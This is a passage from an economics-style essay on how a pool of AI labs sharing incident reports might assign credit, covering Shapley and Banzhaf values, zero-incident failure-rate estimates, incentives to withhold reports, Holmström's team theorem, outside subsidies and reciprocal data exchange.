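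A record's value also depends on the other records in the pool. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) proposes averaging that value over many datasets that could have come from the same source. It would be hard to estimate what those datasets look like from a pool with a few dozen serious incidents.

These experiments mostly value single records, and a lab's total should be steadier than the value of any one report. But Diehl and Wilson found that whoever picks the value function can also favour whole groups of records. They conclude that the axioms become legitimate in practice only if the people affected agree on how to score the outcomes. Members of a pool should therefore agree on the value function before anyone files a report. The operator could also calculate credits under several reasonable value functions and avoid paying for differences that appear under only one.

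Another option is the Banzhaf value, which gives every group equal weight in the average. Its rankings were more stable than Shapley's on seven of the eight datasets that Tamine and colleagues tested. But the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy the efficiency axiom, because its credits don't generally add up to the value of the pool.

### A lab with no incidents

If v counts flaws, lab D adds nothing to any group, so the null player axiom gives it no credit. The axiom also gives no credit to a fifth lab, E, which has nothing to report because it has never monitored its agents. D may have spent heavily on avoiding failures, while E doesn't know whether it had any.

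The two come apart if v measures information about failure rates. A Gamma distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about how often something happens. It has two parameters, called shape and rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. Suppose that before it sees any data, the pool uses a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1, so it expects one incident per unit of exposure. If incidents occur independently and at a constant frequency, a record of k incidents in t units of exposure adds k to the shape and t to the rate. The expected number of incidents per unit is then

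(1 + k) / (1 + t)

For D, k is 0 and t is 9, so the expected failure rate falls from 1 to 0.1. D's clean record has given the pool a lot of information, so D is no longer a null player.

The pool learns nothing from E's record. If a lab's monitoring catches a fraction q of its incidents, t units of exposure with no detected incidents are only as informative as qt units of perfectly monitored exposure, and the expected rate becomes 1 / (1 + qt). With monitoring that catches a third of incidents, D's nine units would lower the expected rate only to 0.25. For E, q is zero and the expected rate stays at 1. The null player axiom then gives E nothing and D something, which is surely right. The pool has to estimate q, perhaps by planting harmless test failures and counting how many the lab's monitoring catches.

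*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simpler rule from medicine. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. By this rule, after 900 test runs without a failure, the upper limit of the interval is about 0.33% per run.

The rule is pessimistic by design, which can distort comparisons. A lab with one failure in 900 runs has an observed rate of 0.11%. If the pool used the 3/n rule for clean labs and observed rates for the others, a clean lab with 900 runs would look three times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers may mix methods in this way when they use the rule in comparisons.

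The Gamma calculation also has a weakness, because its result depends on the starting assumption, or prior. Two common priors meant to assume as little as possible would put D's expected rate at 0.11 and 0.06, almost a factor of two apart. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have been observed, and recommend using whatever real information is available. The labs in the pool would have to agree on that information before they knew which of them would benefit.

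To turn this into credit, the pool needs to measure how much uncertainty each group of labs removes. The starting distribution has a variance of 1. After t units of exposure, the variance averages 1 / (1 + t) over the incident counts that this distribution predicts, a reduction of t / (1 + t). The uncertainty row in the table shows this reduction, with t as the group's total exposure. D has nine times A's exposure but less than three times its share, because each additional unit of exposure removes less uncertainty.

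The formula does not depend on how many incidents occurred, so a lab with nine incidents in nine units would get the same credit as D. If the pool instead credited the actual reduction in variance from each record, labs could earn more by leaving incidents out. D's clean record brings the variance down to 0.01, but a record with nine incidents would bring it down only to 0.1.

All this assumes that the labs share one underlying failure rate, which the example gives reason to doubt. Even if B's repeated failure counts only once, A, B and C had five incidents in a quarter of the total exposure, and D had none in the other three quarters. If all four labs had the same failure rate, the chance of all five incidents falling in that quarter would be (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. D is probably doing something differently, or running safer kinds of systems. Finding out which may be worth more than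 any single incident report, but a value function built on one shared rate would not measure that value.

### Credit that rewards failure

When v counts reports or flaws, a lab needs failures to earn credit. Suppose a lab can spend 4 units to prevent a near miss that would cost it 5 in repairs and reputation. Without credit, the lab pays for prevention. If the pool pays 6 for a flaw that nobody else has reported, the lab gains 1 by letting the near miss happen and reporting it, but loses 4 by preventing it. Any credit above 1 would make the lab better off not preventing the near miss.

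A lab is unlikely to stage a catastrophe for this money, because the losses would far exceed any credit. The risk is greater with near misses that cost the lab little, which the law also mostly leaves to voluntary reporting. A lab might spend slightly less on prevention. But a lab that deliberately provokes failures inside a secure test environment is doing safety research, and a pool should pay for the results. The incentive becomes perverse when the failures can affect people outside the lab.

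One reply is to give labs credit for detecting and analysing an incident, but none for having had it. A lab would earn credit for finding the cause, writing a test that other labs can run, or showing that a fix works. D could then earn credit too, by analysing failures that other labs reported. However, somebody would have to judge the quality of the analysis, which is slower and more open to dispute than counting flaws. Large labs with staff to spare would also have an advantage, and a small lab with an important incident might have little reason to send a bare description of it. Credit would still depend partly on failure, because the lab where an incident occurred has the logs and is usually best placed to analyse it.

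Counting exposure breaks the link more thoroughly, since under the uncertainty formula a lab gains nothing from an extra incident. But it gives the same credit for an uneventful month as for a detailed account of a new kind of failure, which other labs need to fix their own systems. It also favours the labs with the most users and requires labs to reveal how much their systems are used, which competitors would like to know. The pool would also need to weight different kinds of exposure, because an hour of answering questions about recipes is hardly comparable to an hour of running code on a company's servers.

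A third approach is to cap credit for repeated failures. B would be paid for the first report on flaw 3 and little or nothing for the next four. This removes B's financial reason to let the flaw persist, but also its reason to report that it did. A fifth occurrence can show that the first fix failed, which other labs that copied the fix would want to know.

A pool could combine the three by giving modest credit for audited exposure and more for analysis, and by capping credit for repeats. That seems better than giving credit for each flaw. The pool would then have several separate kinds of credit to add together.

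### When credits from different categories add up

The additivity axiom allows experts to score the pool one category at a time. If the pool's worth is the sum of its worth in several categories, a lab's total credit is the sum of its credits in each. The Frontier Model Forum's three categories (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern) could each have their own experts and value function. Ghorbani and Zou use the same property to break a record's value down into its contributions to individual test cases.

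Categories can also have different weights. If security reports get weight w and misuse reports get weight 1 − w, then

total credit = w × (security credit) + (1 − w) × (misuse credit)

The pool can change the weights w every year without recalculating anything else. Tamine and colleagues use this to measure how far the weights can move before the ranking of contributors changes. It would be sensible for a pool to run this check before its members argue about priorities.

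However, the category credits add up to the correct reward only if the worth of the whole pool equals the sum of the worths of its categories.

A cap on payments makes them no longer additive. Suppose lab A earns a credit of 9 for security reports and another 9 for misuse reports, and the pool pays no lab more than 12 a year. The credits add up to 18, but A receives 12. Once A has filed its security reports, its misuse reports can bring in at most 3 more, however useful they are to other labs.

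A limit on the fund has a similar effect. Suppose A's security reports and B's misuse reports are worth 9 each, but the fund holds only 12. If the pool scores each category separately and adds the results, it owes the labs 18. The correct Shapley credits are 6 each, the average of the 9 each lab adds alone and the 3 it adds when the other is already counted. To get that answer, the pool must treat both categories as one game with the limit built into v.

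Reports from different categories may also be worth more together than separately. Suppose lab A reports a jailbreak and lab B describes a group of attackers that uses it. Each report is worth 2 units alone, but the two are worth 10 together because other labs can use both to recognise and block the attack. Scoring each category separately gives A and B 2 units each and leaves 6 unassigned, while scoring the categories together gives them 5 each.

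The pool could correct the sum by adding a third game for the combination, worth 6, which A and B would split equally. This is manageable for one pair of categories, but ten categories form 45 pairs, plus larger combinations, and someone would have to estimate a value for each.

The pool also can't recover these connections from the credits alone. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different games can have identical Shapley values. For example, three labs each get a credit of 6 if each lab's reports add 6 regardless of the others, and also if the reports are worth 18 together and nothing in any smaller group. Losing one lab would reduce the pool's value by 6 in the first case and by all 18 in the second.

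Tian and colleagues study this problem in choosing training data. The records with the highest Shapley values may all fill the same role, so a buyer who picks by score can do no better than one who picks at random. They score each role separately and give diminishing returns to data that fills a role already covered. A pool deciding which reports to request next should do something similar, rather than simply asking for more from whichever lab has the most credit.

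Additivity can also mislead a pool that sets credit to offset the harm a lab suffers from reporting, because the harm from a second report may depend on the first. Suppose a lab has two incidents to report, in different categories, and would receive a credit of 6 for each. Either report alone would harm its reputation by 5 on the same scale, for a net gain of 1. But two reports look like a pattern, so the second would do 9 in harm. Filing both would bring 12 in credit and 14 in harm, so the lab will file only one. A second report can also do less harm than the first, if customers who have already heard about one incident barely react to the next. The pool therefore has to look at a lab's reports together to know whether its credit offsets the harm.

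This weakens additivity as an argument for the Shapley formula, but it isn't a reason to abandon the formula, which a pool can apply to one value function for all categories. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, call the axiom's normative appeal "arguably weaker" than that of the other three, and show that two conditions about manipulation can replace it. The first is that a group of players can't gain by shifting claimed worth among its own members if the group's total and what outsiders add to it stay the same. The second is that a group can't gain when its own worth falls and every other group's worth is unchanged. For any number of players except two, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets these conditions along with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

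For a pool of competing labs, protection against manipulation is probably a more persuasive argument than additivity, but that protection is limited. Basteck and Huettner give an example in which two players raise their combined Shapley payoff by misstating their contributions in a way that also changes what a third player appears to add. The only efficient and symmetric rule that also prevents this is equal division, which would give lab E as much credit as every other lab.

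## Efficiency when labs can withhold reports

The efficiency axiom requires the credits to add up to the worth of what the labs have reported, regardless of how much more they know. If the labs know of ten flaws and report four, a pool that pays 6 units per flaw satisfies the axiom by paying out 24 units. The pool also satisfies the axiom if the labs report nothing and it pays out nothing.

Labs have a reason to withhold reports if reporting would hurt their reputations, and another if it brings no reward. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), underreporting is likely in two AI incident databases because both rely on volunteers and offer them no reward.

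### Reporting costs in the three-lab example

In the example with four flaws, lab A reported flaws 1 and 2, B reported 2 and 3, C reported 4, and their credits were 9, 9 and 6. Suppose that A loses 8 units by reporting flaw 1, perhaps because the report embarrasses it in front of a large customer, and that a lab loses 1 unit for any other report it files. B and C still gain by reporting everything. A can report both of its flaws, only flaw 1, only flaw 2, or neither.

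| A reports | A's credit | A's cost | A's net gain | Worth of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws 1 and 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 24 |
| Flaw 1 only | 6 | 8 | −2 | 24 |
| Flaw 2 only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Lab A does best by reporting only flaw 2. The pool's worth then falls from 24 to 18, and the credits become 3, 9 and 6, which add up to 18. Someone auditing the pool would find every axiom satisfied and no sign that flaw 1 exists.

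The formula also ignores the work a lab put into a report. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs, 2025) describes the same problem in data markets. If a buyer pays only for marginal value, contributors whose data turns out to add almost nothing receive nothing, even though someone had to collect and assess it. A lab might spend a month investigating an incident and then discover that three other labs had already explained it.

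### When withholding is a loss to everyone

Whether A's silence is a social loss depends on where the 8 units go. Suppose first that all 8 are legal fees and staff time, and that documenting a flaw really is worth 6 units to the world. Reporting flaw 1 would then use 8 units to produce 6, so society is better off by 2 units if A stays silent.

If 5 of the 8 units are instead business that moves from A to B and C, the labs as a group lose only 3 units from the report, and withholding it wastes 3 units of net benefit. In this example, withholding the report is a social loss whenever more than 2 of the 8 units go to B and C.

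B and C could fix this themselves if they knew that A had something to report. A needs 2 more units to make reporting flaw 1 worthwhile, and B and C would gain 5 from the report, so they could pay A the 2 units and still come out ahead. But A can hardly tell them it has something to report without revealing much of what it wants to hide.

The fund's price could also be wrong. If flaw 1 could injure people who have no dealings with any of the labs, documenting it may be worth far more than 6, and A's failure to report it would be a serious loss even if all 8 units were legal fees.

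### The participation condition

The participation condition requires that a lab do at least as well by reporting as by staying silent. Let xᵢ be lab i's credit and cᵢ its cost of reporting. Let bᵢ(N) be what the lab gains from reading the pool when everyone reports, and bᵢ(N∖i) what it gains when everyone except lab i does. The condition is then

xᵢ − cᵢ + bᵢ(N) ≥ bᵢ(N∖i)

A lab usually learns nothing from its own reports, so if a silent lab can still read the database, the two reading terms are equal and cancel. What remains is xᵢ ≥ cᵢ: the credit has to cover the cost. (If silence meant losing access, the right-hand side would be smaller and reporting more attractive.)

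The condition must hold for each report and for the lab's reports together. Lab A meets it overall, because it would break even by filing both of its reports, but it still withholds flaw 1.

Textbooks on cooperative games use a different test, individual rationality, which requires that a player get at least its stand-alone value, v({i}). The Shapley value passes this test whenever a player adds at least as much to any group as it is worth alone. But the test assumes that a lab that stays out can't use the other labs' reports. In an open pool, a lab can free ride by reading those reports without contributing its own.

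The stand-alone test is the right one for a closed exchange. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies participants who have different data collection costs and can either share data or work alone. In one example, three participants pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per sample, and each wants to minimise the sum of its estimation error and collection costs. Under the paper's formulas, their totals are about 3.6, 5.1 and 6.3 if they work alone. The combined total is lowest when the participant with the lowest cost per sample collects all the data for everyone. The other two then have totals of about 1 each, but the collector's total rises to 4.2, so it would rather leave. A pool that relies on the lab with the lowest reporting costs could have the same problem.

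Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, study the case where people who stay out still enjoy the good. They note that the participation condition is stricter than individual rationality, and test it on a classic scheme in which each person pays a price based on how much they value the good.

In one of the paper's examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of money. If both join, they contribute 2 and 3 units and get 5 units of the public good, which gives the first person a score of 4.22 on the paper's measure of satisfaction. If the first person stays out, the second still funds 3 units, and the first keeps all their own money and scores 5.20. Funding the good alone would give the first person 2.39, so joining is much better than acting alone but worse than free riding.

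Saijo and Yamato prove that, under this scheme, the range of cases in which everyone wants to join shrinks to nothing as the group grows. A more elaborate scheme may not help, since Wakayama and Yamato find that when participation is voluntary, letting people contribute what they like may produce more of the good than any scheme designed to be efficient.

Labs can start free riding before they have anything to report. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) observes that once data exists, giving everyone a copy is best, because copying is free. But people who know in advance that they will get everyone else's data have less reason to pay to collect their own. For a lab, collecting data means monitoring its agents and investigating what goes wrong.

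### Overlapping and complementary data

Lab A's credit of 9 is more than the 6 it adds to the full pool, because it includes half the credit for flaw 2, which B reported anyway. With overlapping data, Shapley credit tends to exceed what the pool would lose if the lab stayed silent, and the pool loses less when one lab does. A would report flaw 2 at any cost up to 3, although v gives no value to a second report of the same flaw. (In practice, a second report might be useful as confirmation.)

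Complementary data has the opposite problem. Suppose an attacker moves through the systems of three labs and each lab has the logs for one stage. The full reconstruction is worth 18 units, and a partial one is worth nothing. By symmetry, each lab gets 6 units of credit. If reporting costs the labs 7, 1 and 1 units, the first lab withholds its logs because its cost exceeds its credit, and all 18 units are lost. Reporting would have cost the three labs 9 units in total, half of what the reconstruction was worth.

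Each lab adds 18 to the full pool, so paying every lab its full marginal contribution would cost 54 units for a finding worth 18. In the four-flaw example, the same rule would cost 18 units out of 24. In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) note this pattern in data markets, where paying each seller what the buyer would lose without that seller costs more than Shapley payments when data sources complement each other, and less when they duplicate each other.

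Complementary data makes free riding harder in one respect. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast all-or-nothing public goods, where efficient provision can be an equilibrium even though participation is voluntary, with goods that people can provide more or less of, where full participation may not be an equilibrium. In the attack example, the lab with a cost of 7 knows that if it stays silent, it won't get the finding either. If the finding would save that lab 2 units in its own operations, reporting brings it 8 units in all, which is more than its cost. A lab with a duplicate report can stay silent and still read the other lab's version.

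### Holmström's theorem on teams

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is the standard result on why groups that divide everything they produce tend to produce too little. It starts from six premises, which Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out along with a full proof:

1. The team has at least two members, each of whom chooses how much effort to make.
2. Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, without increasing returns, and the cost of effort rises smoothly too.
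3. Members care only about their pay minus the cost of their own effort.
4. The best outcome for the team as a whole requires some effort from everyone.
5. Nobody can observe another member's effort, so pay can depend only on the team's total output.
6. Pay always adds up to exactly the team's output.

Under these premises, no way of dividing the output makes the best effort levels an equilibrium, because at least one member would always gain by doing less.

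At the best effort levels, the last bit of effort costs about as much as it adds to output, so a member who slacks off enough to reduce output by 1 unit saves about 1 unit. To deter this, the member's pay has to fall by at least 1. Because nobody knows who slacked off, everyone's pay has to fall by that much. In a team of three, total pay would have to fall by at least 3 when output falls by only 1, which premise 6 rules out.

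Premise 6 is the efficiency axiom, which a pool using Shapley credit accepts for every set of reports it might receive. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are reasonable approximations for labs. Premise 5 fails for reports because the pool can see which lab filed each one. If only one lab knows about a flaw, its Shapley credit equals the full value of reporting the flaw, so it has exactly the right incentive to report, apart from any loss to the lab that is a gain to a rival.

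The theorem applies better to work that the pool can't see. Suppose three labs investigate an attack together and the pool receives only the finished analysis. Each lab could spend 4 more units on the investigation and raise the analysis's worth by 6. If they share the credit equally, each lab gets only 2 of the 6 units it adds, so none makes the effort.

The pool can reduce this problem by observing more than one total. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a balanced scheme can generally achieve the best outcome if output has enough separate dimensions. The number of dimensions has to exceed the total number of choices the members make, divided by one less than the number of members. Six labs making one choice each would need two dimensions, since 6/5 is more than 1. With three choices each, they would need four. A pool that records who supplied which logs, tests and explanations may well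 have enough, although the result assumes that everyone knows how burdensome each choice is for the lab making it.

Premise 2 also fails for the attack whose logs are split among three labs, because each lab either files its logs or doesn't. If the pool knows what to offer each lab, it can promise each one more than its cost for a complete finding and nothing otherwise. This never breaks the budget, because an incomplete finding is worth nothing and the labs are paid nothing for it. So Holmström's theorem doesn't explain why the 18 units are lost.

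### When only the lab knows its costs

The Shapley formula can produce those offers if the pool subtracts costs from the value function. In the attack example, the finding is worth 18 − 9 = 9 after costs, and each lab's share is 3. Adding back each lab's costs gives payments of 10, 4 and 4, which total 18 and leave every lab better off for reporting.

But the pool has to ask the labs for their costs. If the lab with a cost of 7 claims 10, the finding seems to be worth 6 after costs, and the lab's payment rises from 10 to 12. Fan and colleagues find a similar weakness in data markets where a platform uses sellers' declared costs to decide how much data to take from each. Paying sellers by Shapley value, or by what the buyer would lose without their data, gives them a reason to misstate their costs.

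A cleverer rule usually can't avoid this in large groups, as Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. In their model, a group makes a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, and each member privately knows how much they would gain or lose. If these private values are independent, then under mild conditions the probability that the group makes an efficient "yes" decision goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

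Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why. Members who would lose exaggerate their losses to get more compensation, and members who would gain understate their gains to pay less. Only the risk of blocking a project they want discourages them from lying. In a large group, one member's claim hardly affects the decision, so this risk almost disappears.

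An invented example shows how quickly the problem appears. Suppose a finding needs logs from every lab in a group and is worth 5 units per lab. Each lab's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 7, and only that lab knows which. The average cost is 4, less than the value per lab, so a large group should almost always produce the finding.

With two labs and a finding worth 10, a rule exists that always makes the right decision. Under this rule, the pool abandons the finding if both labs claim a cost of 7. If one claims 7 and the other claims 1, it pays 7 to the first and 3 to the second. If both claim 1, it pays each 5. A lab whose cost is 1 gains 2 or 4 by telling the truth, an average of 3. If it claims 7, it gains 6 when the other lab claims 1 and nothing otherwise, which also averages 3, so it has no reason to lie.

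With six labs, no balanced rule can go ahead every time the finding is worth more than it costs. A lab that falsely claims 7 is now less likely to block the finding, so the rule has to reward honesty more. Such a rule would have to leave the labs a combined gain of at least 9 units on average, but the finding produces only 6.75. The finding is worth more than it costs in 66% of cases, but the best balanced rule goes ahead in only about 47%. With hundreds of labs, the pool would have to pay nearly every lab 7 for a finding worth 5 per lab, so the finding would almost never go ahead.

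Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, give a short proof for two types of member. They note that the problem disappears when the project would be worthwhile even if everyone had the high cost. In the example, the pool could pay every lab 7 for a finding worth more than 7 per lab. Pools should therefore have less trouble with findings that are clearly very valuable.

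Only some of the premises hold for an incident pool.

| Premise | In an incident pool |
|---|---|
| Only the lab knows its cost | Mostly holds, since outsiders can't see which customers are about to leave |
| Costs are independent | Doubtful, since one court ruling can raise every lab's legal risk |
| Everyone has to agree | Holds for a finding split among labs, but not for a flaw that one lab can report alone |
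| The group is large | Fails for a pool of six, though the example shows some loss even there |
| The group pays for itself | Holds unless an outsider adds money |

Efficiency seems possible when private information is not independent. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004) gives an example with two people who each value a public good at either 0 or 1. If their values are independent and the good costs between 2/3 and 1, no voluntary scheme can provide it every time it is worthwhile. But if each person thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has the same value, a voluntary scheme can do so by adding side bets, in which each person wins or loses money depending on what the other reports. People with different values have different beliefs about the other person, so the organiser can design bets that compensate exactly those who would otherwise refuse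 to take part.

This stops working if two people can have the same beliefs about others but value the good differently. Neeman adds a third type, who values the good at 0 but has the beliefs of someone who values it at 1, and free riding returns. Labs are probably in this position. After a major lawsuit, two labs might agree that reporting has become expensive for everyone, while only one has an incident it would be ashamed to reveal. A lab also seems unlikely to sign a contract under which it owes money because of what a competitor said.

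### Paying from outside the pool

The usual response to both theorems is to bring in an outsider who doesn't have to balance the budget. Holmström saw this as a reason for teams to have a principal, such as an owner. In the version Border describes, each member gets a bonus larger than their cost of effort if the team reaches its target, and nothing if it falls short. The bonuses total less than the team's output, and the outsider can keep the rest. Slacking off is no longer worthwhile, because a member who did so would lose the whole bonus.

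*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) names repeated play as the other simple solution. Members who expect to work together for years can promise each other bonuses and keep those promises to protect the relationship. Labs deal with each other repeatedly, but this solution works only if they notice when one of them cheats, and a lab that withholds a report is trying to hide that it is cheating.

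When costs are private, the outsider has to add money. In the example with six labs, honest reporting required a combined gain of 9 units and the finding produced 6.75, so an average subsidy of 2.25 units would let the pool make the right decision every time. The outsider would have to know how likely each cost was. Offering every lab 7 units is simpler and requires knowing only the highest cost, but it pays 42 units for a finding worth 30, and the labs with a cost of 1 keep most of what they receive. The shortfall grows with the number of labs and approaches 2 units per lab.

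A group bonus also needs a target. A factory owner may know roughly what a hard-working team can produce, but the people running a pool don't know how many incidents its members had. If the labs file three reports in a year when the target was ten, they may have hidden seven incidents or prevented them. A bonus for reaching ten would punish the labs for a safe year and encourage them to pad the pool with trivial reports. The outsider would also save money whenever the labs missed the target, so it might be tempted to set the target too high.

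An outsider could instead pay every lab its full marginal contribution, which comes to 54 units for the finding worth 18. Besides being expensive, this rewards labs for splitting up findings. A lab that held all the logs would earn 18 by reporting them under one identity, but could earn 54 by dividing them among three.

It isn't obvious who the outsider would be. Insurers have money at stake in AI accidents and would benefit from better data, but they may also prefer silence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for limiting liability, and that findings about an incident then stay undisclosed. A government has a broader interest in preventing harm, but it would be using public money to pay some of the world's richest companies to report their own failures.

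*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments make voluntary, anonymised reporting easier, so that it becomes "the path of least resistance, not a reputational risk". This helps meet the participation condition by lowering the cost of a report instead of raising the credit. If anonymity reduced A's cost of reporting flaw 1 from 8 units to 5, A would report it for the ordinary credit of 6.

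## Efficiency when the reward is access to the database

A pool without an outside funder can reward labs with access to the reports. Economists call this reward non-rival because one lab's use of the reports doesn't reduce what is available to the others.

Suppose each of the four flaws in the earlier example is worth 6 units to any lab that knows about it. If all three labs read everything, each gains knowledge worth 24 units, for a total of 72. The efficiency axiom requires a total of 24, so the pool would have to withhold reports that it could share at no loss.

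### Weak efficiency

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, studied organisations that pool data to train a model. Each one's reward is its own version of the model, whose quality depends on what the organisation contributed. The paper replaces efficiency with two conditions. No reward can be worth more than the model trained on everybody's data, and at least one must be worth exactly that much. The paper calls the second condition weak efficiency.

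They then scale the rewards to Shapley values:

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v(N)

Here rᵢ is the worth of organisation i's reward, φᵢ is its Shapley value, φ* is the largest Shapley value in the group, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the members choose. In the four-flaw example, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 9, 9 and 6. If ρ is 1, A and B get full access, worth 24, and C gets access worth 16. If ρ is 0.5, C's access is worth 19.6. If ρ is 0, every lab gets access worth 24, whatever it contributed.

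Sim and colleagues introduced ρ because strict proportionality can leave a member worse off than it would be alone. In their example, two parties' data is worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, so the Shapley values are 5 and 3. The first party gets the full model, worth 8. The second gets three fifths of that, or 4.8, which is less than the 5 it would have had alone. Lowering ρ to about 0.92 raises the second party's reward to 5.

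Lowering ρ does not help a lab with no credit, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Lab E, which never monitored its agents and has nothing to report, may need the warnings most, but it would get no access unless ρ were exactly 0.

Sim and colleagues make a model less valuable by adding random noise to the other parties' data. Reducing the value of an incident report is harder, because a vague description of a flaw may be useless or may be all that a good engineer needs.

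*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) presents a later version of the scheme that measures each contribution as a ratio. A lab that raises a group's worth from 6 to 18 scores 2, because it adds twice the group's existing worth, while a lab that raises it from 12 to 18 scores 0.5. The first lab to join scores nothing. The paper argues that improving a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% should count for more than improving a strong one's from 90% to 92%, which is already true under the ordinary Shapley value because 10 percentage points are more than 2.

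With the four flaws and ρ at 1, the ratio version cuts C's access from 16 to 12.6. This happens because C has so little data that A and B score highly when they join it, which seems a poor reason to give C less access.

*A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a condition called balanced reciprocity, which requires that any two members gain equally from each other's participation. The paper proves that only one set of rewards can meet both this condition and weak efficiency, if a lab that stays out keeps just the value of its own data. In the example, the rewards are 24, 24 and 18. Each lab learns about two new flaws, and C misses one of the three it could have learned about.

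### Credit counted separately for each recipient

A single value function can't represent labs learning different amounts from the same report. A report on flaw 2 is news to C but not to B, which found that flaw on its own. *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (Akrami and Chaudhury, 2026) uses a model without money that accounts for this difference by counting credit separately for each recipient.

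In the model, each lab decides what fraction of its data to send to each other lab. If uⱼ is the value to lab j of everything it receives, and cᵢⱼ is lab i's credit for its part in that value, then the credits for each recipient must satisfy

Σᵢ cᵢⱼ = uⱼ

So the efficiency axiom still applies, but once for each recipient. The pool can calculate the credits with the Shapley formula. A good exchange then has to meet two further conditions:

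- **Reciprocity:** the value each lab receives equals the total credit it earns from the others, or uᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ.
- **Core stability:** no group of labs could make every one of its members strictly better off by leaving and exchanging only its own data.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Sharing nothing is reciprocal, since every lab earns nothing and receives nothing, and no group can improve on an exchange in which everybody shares everything. Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, proved that an exchange meeting both conditions always exists, as long as extra data never makes a lab worse off and small changes in data have small effects. They wanted reciprocity because its absence seems to discourage sharing. Hospitals, for instance, may hold back clinical trial data if they doubt they will get similar access in return.

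Suppose each of the three labs receives 2 units of value for every flaw it learns about. With full sharing, A learns about flaws 3 and 4 and B learns about flaws 1 and 4, so each receives 4 units. C learns about flaws 1, 2 and 3 and receives 6.

A earns 2 units of credit for telling B about flaw 1 and 2 for telling C. A and B both tell C about flaw 2, so they split the 2 units equally. A's total is 5, and so is B's by the same reasoning. C earns 2 for telling A about flaw 4 and 2 for telling B, for a total of 4.

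| | Received, full sharing | Credit, full sharing | Received, flaw 2 hidden from C | Credit, flaw 2 hidden from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** | **12** | **12** |

C receives 2 more than it earns, while A and B each receive 1 less. If A and B both hide flaw 2 from C, every figure becomes 4 and the exchange is exactly reciprocal. This arrangement is also core-stable, because A and B already learn everything they can and neither would gain by leaving with C.

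No reciprocal exchange could do better for C. C has one flaw to report, worth 2 to each of two labs, so it can earn, and therefore receive, at most 4.

### Calculating the exchange

We can find the answer by hand for three labs, but larger pools need an algorithm. Akrami and Chaudhury show that the algorithm's speed depends on whether the labs' data is overlapping or complementary.

When labs' data overlap, an algorithm can find a core-stable exchange that is as close to exact reciprocity as the members want. Its running time is polynomial in the number of participants and the accuracy required. It starts with full sharing and sets each lab's credit target with each recipient to zero. It then raises the targets around closed loops of labs, so that what each lab is due to earn always matches what it is due to receive.

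In the example, all six targets rise to 2. Four of the six credits are already 2, but A and B each have a credit of 3 with C, so the algorithm reduces what they share with C until those credits also fall to 2. If A stops telling C about flaw 2, B's credit for that flaw rises from 1 to 2, so B has to stop too. The method works because, with overlapping data, a lab that shares less can lower its own credit, while the other labs' credits stay the same or rise.

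Complementary data breaks this property. If A and B each hold half the log of an attack and A withholds its half from C, B loses its credit too. Correcting one lab's balance can therefore upset another's. Akrami and Chaudhury prove that finding even an approximately fair and stable exchange is then PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria. Problems in this class always have a solution, but no fast general method for finding one is known. The result holds even when the Shapley credits are easy to calculate.

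Computational hardness describes how worst-case solving time grows with the size of the problem, so a pool of six labs could probably still compute an acceptable exchange. The pool might have more trouble explaining to a member why the exchange involves withholding a particular log.

Neither of these results counts what a lab loses by sharing. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) includes that loss but drops reciprocity. It proves that a core-stable exchange exists if data brings diminishing returns and a participant loses at least as much by sharing each further piece of data as it did by sharing the one before. If either condition fails, there may be no core-stable exchange, even with three participants.

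The condition on costs is doubtful for incident reports. It holds for a lab whose second report looks like the start of a pattern, but not for one whose first report does nearly all the damage. The condition on returns fails for the split attack log, which is worth nothing until the last piece arrives.

### What hiding a flaw costs

Hiding flaw 2 lowers the total value of the exchange from 14 to 12. A and B still receive 4 units each, so only C learns less. If flaw 2 can injure the people who use C's agents, an arrangement meant to be fair to A and B may also leave those people at risk.

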